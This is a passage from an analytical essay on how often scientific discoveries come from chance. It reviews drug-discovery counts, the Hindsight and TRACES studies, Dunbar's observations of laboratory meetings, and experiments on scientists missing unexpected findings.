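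The lower figure, 23%, is probably closer to what most people mean by serendipity. A patent may cite a paper for a laboratory technique that had little to do with finding the drug, whereas researchers who patent their own drug are more directly connected to it. Even 23% may be too high, because some institutes fund research on several diseases and expect work on one to help with others. McKenna also points out that Sampat's figures can't show what would have happened under looser funding. Scientists with fewer targets might have produced an even wider range of results.

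For *Serendipity in anticancer drug discovery* (2012), Hargrave-Thomas, Yu and Reynisson read three books and one article on the history of drug discovery and recorded each case that involved both a chance event and a person who saw its value. They kept only small-molecule drugs that were approved and in use. This gave 84 of 1,437 drugs, or 5.8%. Laboratory incidents led to 31 of the 84, and observations in patients led to the other 53.

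They then added 263 drugs that were chemically similar to one of the 84 and treated the same condition. This raised the total to 347, or 24.1%, the figure later writers tend to quote. For cancer drugs, the same step raised the count from 13 of 88 to 31 of 88, or 35%.

Whether to include derivatives depends on the question. Penicillin adds 21 of them and the tranquillizer chlordiazepoxide adds 20, but chemists usually make such drugs on purpose once they know that the original works. The 5.8%, which excludes derivatives, is therefore a better measure of how often accidents happen. The 24.1%, which includes them, is more relevant to how much medicine would have lost without the accidents, but it assumes that nobody would have found the original drugs another way. The lists also include at least one drug twice. Dicoumarol appears as a discovery and again, spelled "dicumarol", as a derivative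 of warfarin.

Both figures depend on the choice of books. One is *Happy Accidents*, whose author was looking for stories of chance. Hargrave-Thomas and colleagues think their count is too low because researchers don't always report accidents. But historians also repeat exaggerated stories of accidents, so the count could instead be too high.

López-Muñoz, D'Ocón and colleagues (2025) applied a stricter rule and got a very different answer. In *Did Serendipity Contribute to the Discovery of New Antidepressant Drugs?*, they went back to the original papers on 20 newer antidepressants and judged the discovery of each drug's first important property separately from the discovery of its use against depression. They found no role for chance in 18 of the 20. The exceptions were moclobemide, which chemists had made to lower blood fats, and esketamine, which comes from the anaesthetic ketamine. People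 who took ketamine recreationally had noticed that their mood improved.

Fluoxetine (Prozac) is among the 18 because a team at a drug company set out to make a safer antidepressant that acted on serotonin. But the team started from the observation that diphenhydramine, an antihistamine on Hargrave-Thomas and colleagues' list of serendipitous drugs, had a related effect in the brain. Under the list's rule, fluoxetine doesn't count as a derivative of diphenhydramine because it treats a different condition. The theory that guided the team also drew on antidepressants from the 1950s, which López-Muñoz and colleagues attribute partly to serendipity. Fluoxetine was therefore a planned discovery if its history starts in 1971, when the team formed, but much less so if it starts twenty years earlier.

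### Tracing technologies back to research

The choice of starting date had already caused trouble in the 1960s, when two US agencies tried to find out which research had led to useful technology. The Department of Defense's Project Hindsight examined 20 weapons systems. IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2019) describes how teams of engineers and scientists identified what was new in each system and traced it to earlier "events", going back about 20 years. They defined an event as a novel idea followed by an engineering application. An early version of the report concluded that recent undirected research had contributed very little. After other agencies objected, the final version stated that research had contributed most when it was "oriented".

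In *Project Hindsight*, Sherwin and Isenson compared new weapons with ones that did the same job 10 to 20 years earlier. The improvement came from combining many small innovations, only 10% of which existed when engineers designed the older weapons.

The National Science Foundation, which pays for basic research, responded to Hindsight with a study called TRACES. It covered civilian inventions, including the contraceptive pill and the video tape recorder, and went back as far as the 1850s. About 70% of the events it found were "non-mission" research, which scientists had done without a particular application in mind. This research peaked 20 to 30 years before the invention, just before the period Hindsight covered.

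The 20-year window explains part of the disagreement. According to IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, 70% of the non-mission events in TRACES happened more than 20 years before the invention, compared with 38% of the mission-oriented ones. Applying the window to TRACES would have removed most of the non-mission work and reduced its share from 70% to roughly half, which is still far more than Hindsight found. The rest of the gap probably comes from differences in the technologies studied and the definitions used. Hindsight's definition of an event could leave out science that had no engineering application, while TRACES let each team decide what counted as non-mission. Each study's findings also favored the budget of the agency behind it.

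Medicine had a similar dispute. In the 1970s Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps reported that 62% of the articles essential to later clinical advances came from basic research, and that 41% were not clinically oriented when the work was done. Grant, Green and Mason (2010), in *From bedside to bench*, tried to repeat the study for neonatal intensive care and concluded that the method was not repeatable, reliable or valid. They then surveyed experts to choose five major advances and used publication databases to find the research behind them. Only 2% to 21% of it was basic. Although they warn against reading too much into their own figures and studied a different field, the gap is large enough that the 62% figure shouldn't carry much weight in funding decisions.

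At most, these tracing studies show how much technology depends on research that had no practical goal. None of them measured whether the results surprised the researchers. The lack of a practical goal doesn't establish that, since undirected research can turn out as the scientist expected, and a weapons engineer can find something by accident.

### Why serendipity is hard to count

Anyone who counts serendipitous discoveries has to decide when each one begins and ends. Goodyear's accident with rubber counts as a result of targeted work if his ten years of searching are included, and of untargeted work otherwise. A funder deciding which kind of work to support would draw opposite lessons from the two versions.

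Following a discovery for longer can also change the answer. Yaqub gives the example of Teflon, which Roy Plunkett discovered while looking for a non-toxic refrigerant. At first it was too expensive to be useful. Then the developers of the atomic bomb used it for gaskets that had to resist a corrosive gas, and decades later it went into cooking pans and pacemakers. Yaqub classes Teflon as a solution waiting for a problem if the story stops early, and as the solution to a different problem if the story continues. It could also count as one discovery or as several.

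The amount of serendipity found in the history of antibiotics depends on what is counted. Yaqub traces one chain from the fever remedy quinine, through synthetic dyes and the sulphonamides, to penicillin and Mary Hunt's cantaloupe, and counts eight serendipitous steps, "perhaps more". Hargrave-Thomas and colleagues count only three original drugs in the same history: quinine, sulphanilamide and penicillin.

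Scientists' own accounts of their discoveries are not reliable either. Scientific papers present the work in a logical order and leave out wrong turns. The physicist Richard Feynman used his Nobel lecture to describe how his ideas had really developed, which he said he could not do in a journal. A scientist may also play down an accident for fear of seeming merely lucky. Selman Waksman and his student both claimed credit for the antibiotic streptomycin, but only Waksman mentioned the role of chance. A famous scientist has less to lose by admitting to luck and may even enjoy telling the story. Others claim afterwards that they had a hunch, which nobody can check.

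These distortions could cancel out or add up, and a larger sample won't remove them, because it would draw on the same kinds of papers, proposals and memoirs. The psychologist Kevin Dunbar avoided the problem by sitting in on laboratory meetings and counting unexpected findings as they came up, before anyone knew which ones would matter.

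## Observing scientists when results surprise them

Dunbar, then at McGill University, wanted to record scientific reasoning as it happened. He chose molecular biology because it was producing many discoveries, and approached six well-known scientists who ran laboratories at one American university. All six agreed, and he spent a year, in 1991 and 1992, with four of their groups.

In *How scientists think*, Dunbar describes spending the first four months finding out where new ideas came up. Scientists often could not remember how an idea had developed, and their notebooks and papers left out many of the steps. Weekly laboratory meetings were a better source because one member presented recent results, the others asked questions and proposed explanations, and everyone had to reason aloud. Dunbar recorded these meetings and interviewed the presenter beforehand about their hypotheses and plans,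 and again afterwards to see what had changed.

By the end of the year he had followed 19 projects. He chose them when they had just started or were about to start, so the study avoids much of the bias in case histories that comes from selecting cases after their outcomes are known. Of the four projects he followed in the largest laboratory, two led to discoveries, one failed and one made little progress.

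### Counting surprises in one laboratory

The most detailed count is in *How Scientists Reason* (1994), by Dunbar's graduate student Lisa Baker. She analysed four meetings of that laboratory, an immunology group with 31 members, and classified the results of 70 experimental conditions. A condition is one version of an experiment, such as cells treated with a particular molecule, or untreated cells for comparison. Baker called a result unexpected if the presenter had predicted something else.

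Dunbar and Baker give different counts for the same meetings. Dunbar reports 22 expected findings, 18 unexpected and 30 exploratory, while Baker reports 22, 27 and 21. The difference seems to be nine results that Baker counted as unexpected although the presenter had no hypothesis about them, or none that she could classify. Most of these came from control conditions, which scientists run for comparison. Scientists often know from experience what a control should do without having a theory about it, so they can still be surprised. Baker's 27 is therefore the better count of surprises, since Dunbar's 18 includes only those that Baker could check against a hypothesis.

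Both of them wanted to know whether scientists ignore results that don't fit their expectations, as volunteers in psychology experiments often seem to. Baker's figures suggest that this group didn't ignore such results.

| | Expected findings | Unexpected findings |
|---|---|---|
| Number of findings | 22 | 27 |
| Interactions (exchanges begun by someone other than the presenter) | 23 | 176 |
| Passages of reasoning by the presenter | 43 | 164 |
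| Passages of reasoning by colleagues | 4 | 91 |
| New hypotheses from the presenter | 0 | 19 |
| New hypotheses from colleagues | 0 | 22 |

There were about 6.5 interactions for each of the 27 unexpected findings and one for each expected finding. Dunbar reports the 176 interactions about unexpected findings alongside a count of 18 such findings, which makes the gap look larger than it was. Baker also counted an interaction more than once if it concerned several conditions. One unexpected finding, about how certain cells get into the brain, led to 64 interactions and 17 of the 41 new hypotheses. The others still averaged more than four interactions each, so the gap does not depend on that one finding. But attention was very uneven, and 13 of the 27 unexpected findings led to no new hypothesis.

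A surprising result can contradict a hypothesis, or it can be consistent with the hypothesis but larger or smaller than the scientist predicted. One presenter thought a molecule would protect mice from radiation, and it protected them far better than he expected. Eight of the ten surprises that contradicted a hypothesis led to new hypotheses, compared with four of the eight surprises that were consistent with a hypothesis. We would expect this difference if scientists concentrate on results that threaten their theories, but with so few cases it could be due to chance.

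These meetings were not a random sample. Dunbar writes that he and Baker chose this laboratory because it had many expected and unexpected findings. Baker chose one of the two presenters because an important discovery occurred at his second meeting, and the other for balance. A meeting with a discovery can be expected to include a long discussion of something surprising. The counts are better evidence of how a successful group can treat surprises than of how often surprises happen or how most groups respond.

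Baker also noticed that the group usually used exploratory conditions early in a project, when the researcher was trying to find out what mattered. One scientist, for example, suspected that some member of a class of molecules helped cells bind, and tried several to see which did. Baker's impression, which she did not test statistically, was that exploratory results received more attention than expected ones but less than surprises.

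### The claim that over half of results are unexpected

According to a much-repeated version of Dunbar's work, more than half of scientific results are unexpected. The Wilson Quarterly's *Better Science Through Failure* traces this claim to journalist Jonah Lehrer's January 2010 article in *Wired*. Lehrer's passage, reproduced on the Foresight Institute page *learning from science*, gives the figure as more than 50% of the data, and more than 75% in some laboratories.

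The likely source is a later paper with a larger sample. In *Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind*, Fugelsang, Stein and colleagues (2004) analysed 12 meetings from three of Dunbar's laboratories. The meetings covered 165 experiments with 417 results, of which 223 (53%) were inconsistent with the scientists' predictions. The three groups worked on bacteria, parasites and viruses, so they were apparently the ones Baker had not studied. If so, the 53% does not result from choosing a laboratory with many surprises.

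The figure still needs qualification because Fugelsang and colleagues sorted every result into consistent or inconsistent, with no category for exploratory work. That choice matters, since surprises were 39% of all results in Baker's data but 55% of those for which the presenter had a prediction. Many of the 165 experiments also tested new methods, which often fail at first. The claim about 75% is harder to trace. Fugelsang and colleagues pooled the three laboratories because their results were remarkably similar, which would be odd if 75% of one laboratory's results had been unexpected.

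The Wilson Quarterly also repeats Lehrer's claim that researchers almost always blamed mistakes for surprising findings, even when the same anomaly appeared several times. The 2004 paper supports the claim that they blamed mistakes, but does not support the claim that they kept doing so when the anomaly recurred.

| Stage | Number of findings | Blamed on the method | Explained by theory |
|---|---|---|---|
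| First appearance | 223 | 196 (88%) | 27 (12%) |
| After the surprise recurred | 84 | 33 (39%) | 51 (61%) |

Between these two stages, the scientists followed up 154 of the 223 surprises by repeating the experiment, changing the method or looking at similar controls. Of these, 84 recurred and 70 did not. The scientists said in interviews that they suspected the method because they knew how often methods go wrong, and the follow-ups suggest they had good reason. They may also have chosen to follow up surprises they already half believed, so repetition may not account for the whole change from 12% to 61%. Nobody knows whether the 69 surprises they did not follow up would have recurred.

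Baker's results look quite different, since only 18 of the 255 passages of reasoning about surprises in the meetings she studied were attempts to explain them away. The studies disagree partly because they counted differently. Fugelsang and colleagues counted each surprise once, by the explanation the scientists gave. Baker counted every passage of reasoning, so a surprise that people argued about for half an hour counted many more times than one they dismissed in a sentence. Counting each surprise once is better for finding out what happens to a typical surprise, and by that count scientists usually suspect a mistake and then check.

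### Which surprises the scientists dropped

Dunbar found that whether scientists paid attention to a surprise depended on how far the project had progressed and which kind of assumption the result contradicted. Core assumptions are those the field's theories depend on, while auxiliary assumptions are those a scientist makes to get the experiment to work, such as how long cells need to grow. Scientists ignored surprises that came early in the project and contradicted only an auxiliary assumption. They paid attention to early surprises that contradicted a core assumption, and to all late surprises.

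Dunbar gives no counts for this pattern, so it is less secure than his other findings, but it makes sense. New experiments often fail for uninteresting reasons, and a scientist who investigated each failure would never finish setting them up. The risk is that a wrong auxiliary assumption, such as the 48-hour rule in Marshall's laboratory, can hide a discovery.

Baker found a related pattern in the immunology group. All six surprises that contradicted a hypothesis and came from a main condition, not a control, led to new hypotheses. Only two of the seven surprises with neither feature did. She warned that neglecting surprises in controls can easily backfire, because an odd control result may mean the experiment isn't measuring what the scientist thinks it is. Rosenberg's team avoided this mistake with cisplatin by taking an odd control result seriously.

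Scientists did not pursue some surprising results because nobody at the meeting could suggest what the results meant. Baker thought that cost and the likely reward also influenced which results they pursued. One researcher did not pursue a finding with broad theoretical implications because he was trying to cure a disease. This is a single case, but it suggests how targeted research could lose discoveries even if it produces as many surprises as other research. Aslan and colleagues could not have detected such a loss, because they studied only the papers that grants produced and not the leads that scientists dropped.

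### What colleagues added

At a meeting of the laboratory that studied HIV, a postdoctoral researcher presented five sets of findings and drew 11 general conclusions from them about how the virus works. His colleagues changed seven of the conclusions, narrowing some, broadening others, and replacing or discarding the rest. Of the inferences Dunbar analysed in this laboratory, 30% combined contributions from more than one person, and 12% from more than two.

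Dunbar was also recording when the immunology group made one of its discoveries. He disguises the diseases and mechanisms to protect the group's identity, but describes the reasoning in the order it happened.

1. A postdoctoral researcher was working with two types of immune cell, one that causes disease in the heart and another that causes disease in the joints. He expected each type to go only to its own organ, but found both types in both places.
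2. The head of the laboratory asked how this could happen, and the researcher did not know. The head then asked a narrower question: what did the two types have in common that let them into the heart?
3. The researcher remembered a colleague's experiments and suggested that both types carried the same chemical modification.
4. Other members built an explanation on this, found that it did not account for all the results, and tried again.
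5. They concluded that entering an organ and starting a disease in it are two separate mechanisms. Until then everyone had assumed that there was only one.

One week, one month, three months and nine months later, Dunbar asked the researcher how the discovery had come about. The researcher never recalled the comparisons that people had made at the meeting, or that the group had worked out the explanation together. This is only one person's memory, but it is a reason to distrust what case histories based on recollection show about colleagues' contributions. If discoverers generally forget these contributions, such histories will make discovery look more solitary than it was, and Yaqub's network-emergent mechanism will seem rarer than it is.

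The group mostly helped interpret surprising results. Presenters had usually noticed these results before the meeting, and Baker found that presenters did more than half of their reasoning about them without prompting. Colleagues then supplied 22 of the 41 new hypotheses. A researcher working alone might therefore notice as many odd results but think of fewer explanations.

Neither Dunbar nor Baker could test this, because they had no comparable group that did not hold meetings. The presenters might have reached the same hypotheses alone or in conversation at the bench, where Baker thought some of the theorizing took place anyway. Moreover, groups in brainstorming experiments generally do no better than individuals. Dunbar objects that those groups are strangers working on arbitrary problems, while members of a laboratory share goals and have overlapping knowledge. His objection is reasonable,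 but he offers it as a prediction for future experiments to test.

All four groups also had leaders who were already known for important discoveries. Dunbar believes they shared a willingness to take risks, since each ran difficult experiments with uncertain prospects alongside safer ones. He did not observe any unsuccessful laboratories, so he can't tell whether they took fewer risks or took just as many and were unlucky. The same problem arises with Fleming's habit of keeping old plates.

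### Near and distant analogies

Writers on creativity often credit discoveries to analogies between distant subjects, such as Ernest Rutherford's supposed comparison of the atom to the solar system. Dunbar counted 99 analogies at 16 meetings, four from each laboratory, including only those that someone used to explain or change an idea.

| What the scientist compared | Analogies | Example |
|---|---|---|
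| Two things in the same organism | 40 | HIV in the body and a version of it built in the laboratory |
| Two different organisms | 57 | The Ebola virus and the herpes virus |
| Biology and something outside it | 2 | A chance laboratory result and a monkey typing Shakespeare |

Scientists used the two distant analogies to explain a point to colleagues, and neither led to a hypothesis. When they wanted a new hypothesis, they tended to look to another organism. A researcher who wanted to know what a gene does in the malaria parasite might search a database for a gene with a similar sequence. If someone had already worked out what that gene does in clams, the researcher could guess that the malaria gene does the same and borrow the clam researchers' methods. Of the 57 comparisons between organisms, 31 came from this kind of search.

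Analogies within one organism more often came from memory. In 31 of the 40, the scientist recalled a specific case, and 22 of those cases were earlier experiments in the same laboratory. Records and long-serving members may therefore help scientists interpret surprises, although Dunbar did not compare laboratories that differed in either.

One distant analogy in a hundred could matter more than all the others, and 16 meetings are too few to rule this out. But all four laboratories were successful, and distant analogies were clearly not part of their ordinary work. Dunbar suspects that scientists add these analogies later, to explain a finished idea to an audience, and that historians then assume the idea came from the analogy.

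According to The Wilson Quarterly, Dunbar found that laboratories whose members all came from one field were much less efficient at solving problems than those that included people from unrelated fields. He studied only four laboratories, so the difference could have many causes, including their size and subject. In his own chapter, Dunbar describes the members as having overlapping backgrounds and slightly different knowledge. That description and the analogies support mixing specialists from neighbouring areas more than bringing in people from entirely different ones.

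### Astronomers, a physicist and botanists

A scientist might examine a surprise more carefully when the head of the laboratory is listening. For *Puzzles and Peculiarities*, Trickett, Schunn and Trafton filmed scientists analysing their own data in their offices to see what happens in private. Two astronomers studied images of a ring-shaped galaxy for 53 minutes. A physicist spent 15 minutes on the output of his computer model of a laser striking a pellet.

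The astronomers remarked on 27 features of their data, of which nine were anomalous and 13 expected. The physicist remarked on nine features, of which four were anomalous and four expected. The researchers could not agree how to classify the rest. They then counted how often the scientists mentioned each feature again.

| Later mentions per feature | Anomalous | Expected |
|---|---|---|
| Astronomers, while looking at the same image | 7.4 | 1.7 |
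| Astronomers, after moving to other images | 8.3 | 0.6 |
| Physicist, while looking at the same image | 5.0 | 1.2 |
| Physicist, after moving to other images | 7.7 | 5.2 |

One anomaly was a large cloud of hydrogen where no stars seemed to be forming. The astronomers proposed explanations, changed the contrast and made new images, but none of this resolved the anomaly. One of them said they couldn't ignore it, and the other suggested that they "gloss over it". They moved on to other features but kept coming back. They proposed four more explanations and considered whether collecting more data would be worthwhile. About 20 minutes after noticing the cloud, they were still discussing it. The physicist similarly said he was finished, then interrupted himself to return to a growth pattern that he had apparently explained earlier.

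These scientists clearly cared about anomalies without a group to prompt them, but the figures probably exaggerate the difference. Trickett and colleagues sometimes classed a feature as anomalous because the scientist had questioned it, and people are likely to keep talking about something they have just questioned. The method also counts only the anomalies that someone mentioned, so the study can't show what share of anomalies scientists notice.

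In *Accommodating surprise in taxonomic tasks*, Alberdi, Sleeman and Korpi (2000) controlled what there was to notice. They gave five professional botanists examples of plants that did and did not belong to a category and asked them to work out what defined it. The defining feature was unusual, so some plants didn't fit the botanists' first ideas. The botanists paid attention to these plants and often responded by recalling a type of plant they had not yet considered, which suggested new features to check.

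*That's Odd! How Scientists Respond to Anomalous Data*, by Trickett, Trafton and colleagues, reports that astronomers and botanists responded differently to anomalies. The botanists searched their theoretical knowledge for an explanation, while the astronomers mostly tested their explanations against the image and compared the odd feature with the area around it. The tasks may explain the difference, since the botanists had a fixed set of examples with a known answer, and the astronomers had new, noisy data that they could display in many ways. Both approaches rely on experience, because scientists have to know what a plant or a galaxy normally looks like. But only eight scientists took part in the two studies, and the astronomers and the physicist had all held doctorates for more than six years, so their behaviour may not be typical of beginners.

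### The floppy-eared rabbits

In all these studies, different scientists faced different surprises, so it is hard to tell how much depended on the person. In *The Case of the Floppy-Eared Rabbits* (1958), the sociologists Bernard Barber and Renée Fox compared two scientists who had met the same surprise. Lewis Thomas at New York University and Aaron Kellner at Cornell had independently injected rabbits with papain, an enzyme that breaks down proteins. Both saw the ears collapse within hours and stand up again a few days later, but only Thomas eventually discovered why.

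Barber and Fox interviewed both men. Thomas was using papain to study damage to the heart and blood vessels. The ears fascinated him, but he saw nothing wrong when he examined them under a microscope. Like most pathologists, he thought of cartilage as inert and did not look at it closely. His other research was going well, so he dropped the question.

Several years later, his main research had stalled and he was teaching pathology to medical students. He injected some rabbits to show the class the effect. This time he cut sections from the ears of treated and untreated rabbits and compared them. The treated ears had lost much of their cartilage matrix, the material between the cells that keeps an ear stiff. The loss was hard to see without a normal ear for comparison, because the cells looked healthy.

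Kellner was interested in muscle, and the damage papain did to his rabbits' heart muscle gave him plenty to study and publish. He also thought cartilage was inert. His laboratory used the collapse of the rabbits' ears as a quick test of whether a batch of the enzyme was potent. Once the collapse was routine, the laboratory no longer treated it as an anomaly that needed explaining.

Both men, then, noticed the ears and held the same belief about cartilage. But Thomas had a reason to return to the problem when he had little else to pursue, and he made a comparison he had left out before. Kellner had a more promising line of work throughout. Continuing with it wasn't obviously a mistake, since he couldn't have known that the ears would turn out to be the better subject.

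Nguyen and Khuc (2022), in *Revisiting the floppy-eared-rabbit serendipity circumstance*, use the story to validate a general theory of serendipity. Two scientists are too few for that, especially since Barber and Fox relied on what the two men remembered after Thomas had succeeded. Comparing Thomas's two attempts is more informative than comparing him with Kellner, because Thomas had the same interest in the ears both times but failed when he was busy and succeeded when he had time and a normal ear for comparison.

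## Experiments on noticing the unexpected

Thomas's two attempts to explain the rabbits' ears differed in several ways at once, so they can't show which difference mattered most. An experiment can separate such factors by presenting many people with the same surprise and changing one condition. In most experiments of this kind, researchers hide something odd in a task and count how many people notice it.

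### A gorilla in the data

These experiments follow the model of a video by the psychologists Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris. Viewers count the passes between basketball players in white shirts, and about half fail to see a person in a gorilla suit walk through the game. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, the failure to notice a visible but unexpected object while attending to something else.

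Yanai and Lercher (2020), in *A hypothesis is a liability*, tested whether a hypothesis has a similar effect on people who analyse data. They made up a dataset of 1,786 people, with each person's body mass index (BMI) and steps on one day, and put men and women in separate files. When steps were plotted against BMI, the points formed a picture of a waving gorilla.

Yanai and Lercher gave one group of students three hypotheses to test: that men and women differ in their average number of steps, that steps and BMI are negatively correlated in women, and that they are positively correlated in men. They also asked this group whether it could conclude anything else. They asked the other group only what it concluded from the dataset.

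| | Found the gorilla | Missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Given three hypotheses | 5 | 14 |
| Given no hypothesis | 9 | 5 |

Sixty-four percent of the students without a hypothesis found the gorilla, compared with 26% of those with one. Yanai and Lercher report an odds ratio of 4.8 (p = 0.034) and describe the first group as almost five times more likely to discover it. This wording exaggerates the effect, because an odds ratio compares the two groups' ratios of finders to non-finders. The ratio of the two percentages is about 2.4. The p-value is one-sided, meaning it counts only differences in the predicted direction. The two-sided value is 0.040.

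Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and Quentin Gronau reanalysed these counts in Bayesian Spectacles' *Redefine Statistical Significance XIX*. They found the counts 5.88 times more probable if hypotheses make people miss the gorilla than if they make no difference, a ratio called the Bayes factor. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should still see about one chance in seven that there is no effect. The factor fell to about 3 when they also allowed for the possibility that hypotheses help people find the gorilla. They think the claim is plausible but want a larger experiment, and their estimate of the effect's size ranges from massive to minuscule.

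Another weakness of the design is that the group with hypotheses may have missed the gorilla because they had more work to do, rather than because a hypothesis narrowed what they looked for. Students could test all three hypotheses without plotting anything, and the tests took time and effort. A third group with an equal amount of unrelated work would have helped to separate the two explanations.

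### Whether anyone can look without a hypothesis

Felin, Koenderink and colleagues (2021), in *The data-hypothesis relationship*, reject the idea that scientists can explore data without a hypothesis. Scientists can't measure everything, so they choose what to record and how to analyse it, and these choices limit what they can find. Each choice also reflects some expectation about what might matter, which Felin and colleagues call a "proto-hypothesis".

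They also doubt that finding a gorilla resembles making a discovery. A meteorologist who fails to notice a gorilla-shaped cloud has missed nothing of scientific interest. Everyone who sees the plot recognizes the gorilla immediately, but the value of a new scientific fact is rarely so obvious.

The comparison with the cloud seems wrong here. As Wagenmakers and Gronau note, the gorilla makes any analysis of correlations in the dataset invalid, so students who reported a correlation without plotting the data made a scientific mistake. The point about recognition is better, because the experiment measures whether people take a basic step that would reveal something odd, but not whether they would understand an oddity that nobody has seen before.

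Much of the remaining dispute is about the word "hypothesis". Felin and colleagues admit that they may seem to stretch it by including hunches and statistical tools. Yanai and Lercher had already written that recognizing a surprising pattern may require a deep understanding of the field. Both sides therefore accept that people need expectations to be surprised, but they disagree about whether it helps researchers to put aside the particular idea they set out to test.

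The two sides also argued over a discovery by the physiologist Denis Noble, one of Felin's co-authors, and his colleagues. In 1979 they found an electric current in the heart that behaved almost exactly as their model predicted but did not reverse direction when it should have, so they called it the "funny" current. Yanai and Lercher used it as an example of data that raised a question nobody had set out to test. But Felin, Koenderink and colleagues pointed out in *Data bias* (2021) that many currents behave the same way, and that this one was funny only to people who knew the model. The discovery is a clear case of theory-led serendipity, but it is compatible with Yanai and Lercher's claim that a narrow assignment can stop people from looking.

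### What experts miss

The students were beginners, but experts can also miss the unexpected. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (2013), Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules, small growths that may be cancerous. The last set of scans included a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists did not report seeing it, although eye tracking showed that most of those 20 had looked straight at it. None of 25 people without medical training saw it.

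One objection to the gorilla experiment is that radiologists lose nothing by filtering out something that never occurs in lungs. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reviews another study that avoids this objection. Fifty radiologists searched chest scans for lung nodules, and the last scan also showed a large breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. Of the 50, 33 did not report the breast mass and 15 did not report the swollen nodes. Hults and colleagues caution that these figures don't measure inattentional blindness precisely, because anyone who noticed one of the problems might then have started looking for others.

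What experts find depends on the question they are asking. In a study of brain scans from 60 patients with known lesions, neuroradiologists doing a routine reading missed the lesions in 21 patients. Two radiologists told to look for that type of lesion found at least one in an average of 55.5 of the 60 patients. This supports Felin and colleagues' view that people find what they have a reason to look for. It also supports Yanai and Lercher's view, because someone with a different question in mind would have missed about a third of the cases.

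In *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, Robson and Tangen (2023) found that expertise can make people less likely to notice something odd. They asked 40 fingerprint analysts and 40 novices to decide whether pairs of prints matched, and hid a gorilla in the last pair. In one version, a large gorilla covered most of the print and looked like thickened ridges. Nine of 20 novices noticed it but only two of 20 analysts, even though the analysts looked for twice as long and were much better at matching prints. Pressure on the finger often thickens the ridges, and analysts learn to ignore this. In the other version, a small gorilla appeared at the edge of the print. Six analysts and four novices noticed it, a difference that could easily be chance.

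The difference for the large gorilla is statistically significant only if the count includes people who first mentioned it when Robson and Tangen asked about it afterwards. But the result fits with a study of police officers that Hults and colleagues describe, in which 58% of trainees and 33% of experienced officers failed to notice a gun on the dashboard during a simulated traffic stop. Guns matter in police work, while thick ridges don't matter to a fingerprint analyst. Experience probably makes people better at noticing the kinds of oddity that have mattered in their work before, and worse at noticing oddities that look like familiar noise. Neither view of the prepared mind, as open or as experienced, is right for both kinds of oddity.

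A laboratory also can't solve the problem by hiring people with better attention. Hults and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 38 articles that found little connection between standard measures of cognitive ability and noticing unexpected objects. They suggest adding a second reviewer with different expectations or a different task. For a research group, this could mean asking a colleague who has no stake in the hypothesis to look through the raw results.

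### Goals that hide the answer

People in these experiments failed to see something, but a scientist may also see an odd result clearly and still learn nothing from it. Dunbar studied this second problem with students before he began recording laboratory meetings. For *Scientific Reasoning Strategies in a Simulated Molecular Genetics Environment* (Dunbar, 1989), he built a computer simulation of François Jacob and Jacques Monod's Nobel Prize-winning research on how bacteria switch on the genes for digesting a sugar only when the sugar is present.

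Dunbar first taught 20 students about genes that switch other genes on. He then gave them three new genes, I, O and P, and asked how these controlled the production of an enzyme. The students could remove genes, change the amount of sugar and measure the enzyme. I and O kept production switched off until sugar was added, and P did nothing.

All 20 students began by looking for a gene that switched production on. They expected that removing it would leave no enzyme, but removing I or O produced a large amount, however much sugar they added. The students responded in three ways:

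- Six kept their hypothesis by changing what counted as evidence. Removing P gave the least enzyme, so they concluded that P was the switch.
- Seven kept searching for a combination of missing genes that would stop production, and eventually gave up.
- Seven set themselves a new goal, which was to explain why there was so much enzyme. Five of them found the answer, and nobody else did.

The successful students did not run significantly more experiments or take significantly more time. But they had chosen their own approach, so they might have been better at the task. Dunbar therefore ran a second study with 20 more students, in which P did switch production on. Students could now achieve their first goal, and 19 did. Although the full mechanism was more complicated, 14 also discovered that I and O switched production off, compared with five in the first study (p ≈ 0.01 by the test Yanai and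 Lercher used).

Dunbar concluded that students had not thought about the surprising results because they were trying to produce a particular one. The second study does not prove this, because changing what P did also changed the evidence students had. Seeing one gene that clearly worked as a switch may have helped them realize that the other two did something else. But Thomas's case also fits Dunbar's conclusion, since he returned to his rabbits' ears only after his main project had stalled. If Dunbar is right, researchers who must deliver one specified result will tend to leave surprises unexplained until they have delivered it or given up.

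### Responses to anomalous data

Reinterpreting evidence is one of several ways to protect a theory. *The Role of Anomalous Data in Knowledge Acquisition* (Chinn and Brewer, 1993) sorts people's responses to anomalous data into seven types, using examples from the history of science and from classrooms.

| Response | Example |
|---|---|
| Ignore the data | Luis Alvarez's team reported a layer of iridium as evidence that a meteor caused a mass extinction. Palaeontologists at a later conference on extinctions did not mention iridium. |
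| Reject the data | Many astronomers blamed Galileo's telescope for what he saw through it. |
| Treat the data as outside the theory | For decades scientists in several fields could regard the random movement of tiny particles in liquid as another field's problem. |
| Set the data aside for later | Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit did not fit Newton's theory, but assumed that the theory would eventually explain it. |
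| Reinterpret the data | Some scientists suggested that Alvarez's iridium had seeped down from the limestone above. |
| Make a minor change to the theory | One opponent of Galileo accepted that the Moon had mountains, but put them inside a perfectly smooth crystal sphere. |
| Change the theory | Chemists who had explained burning by the release of "phlogiston" switched one by one to Lavoisier's oxygen theory. |

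Chinn and Brewer (1998) tested the list in *An Empirical-Test of a Taxonomy of Responses to Anomalous Data in Science* and added an eighth response: saying that one is unsure whether the data are valid.

Only one of these responses involves replacing the theory's central beliefs. The others look stubborn in most of the historical examples, but those examples were selected in hindsight. Chinn and Brewer also mention that physicists ignore reports of perpetual motion machines, which is sensible. They quote the physicist Richard Muller, who estimated that a scientist who dismisses every claim of a great new discovery will be right 95% of the time.

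People often reject data without checking it. Chinn and Brewer describe a chemistry class in which students obtained correct results that contradicted their beliefs. 45% of them decided the results were wrong, and almost half of those could give no specific reason. In experiments by Michael Gorman, participants who had been told that 20% of contradictory results might be errors often assumed that any result against their hypothesis was one of the errors. It would have been better to say "unsure" and run the experiment again.

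### How many oddities are real

The main objection to chasing odd results, as Muller's remark suggests, is that most are noise or mistakes. How serious this objection is depends on how rare real effects are and how much effort it takes to check.

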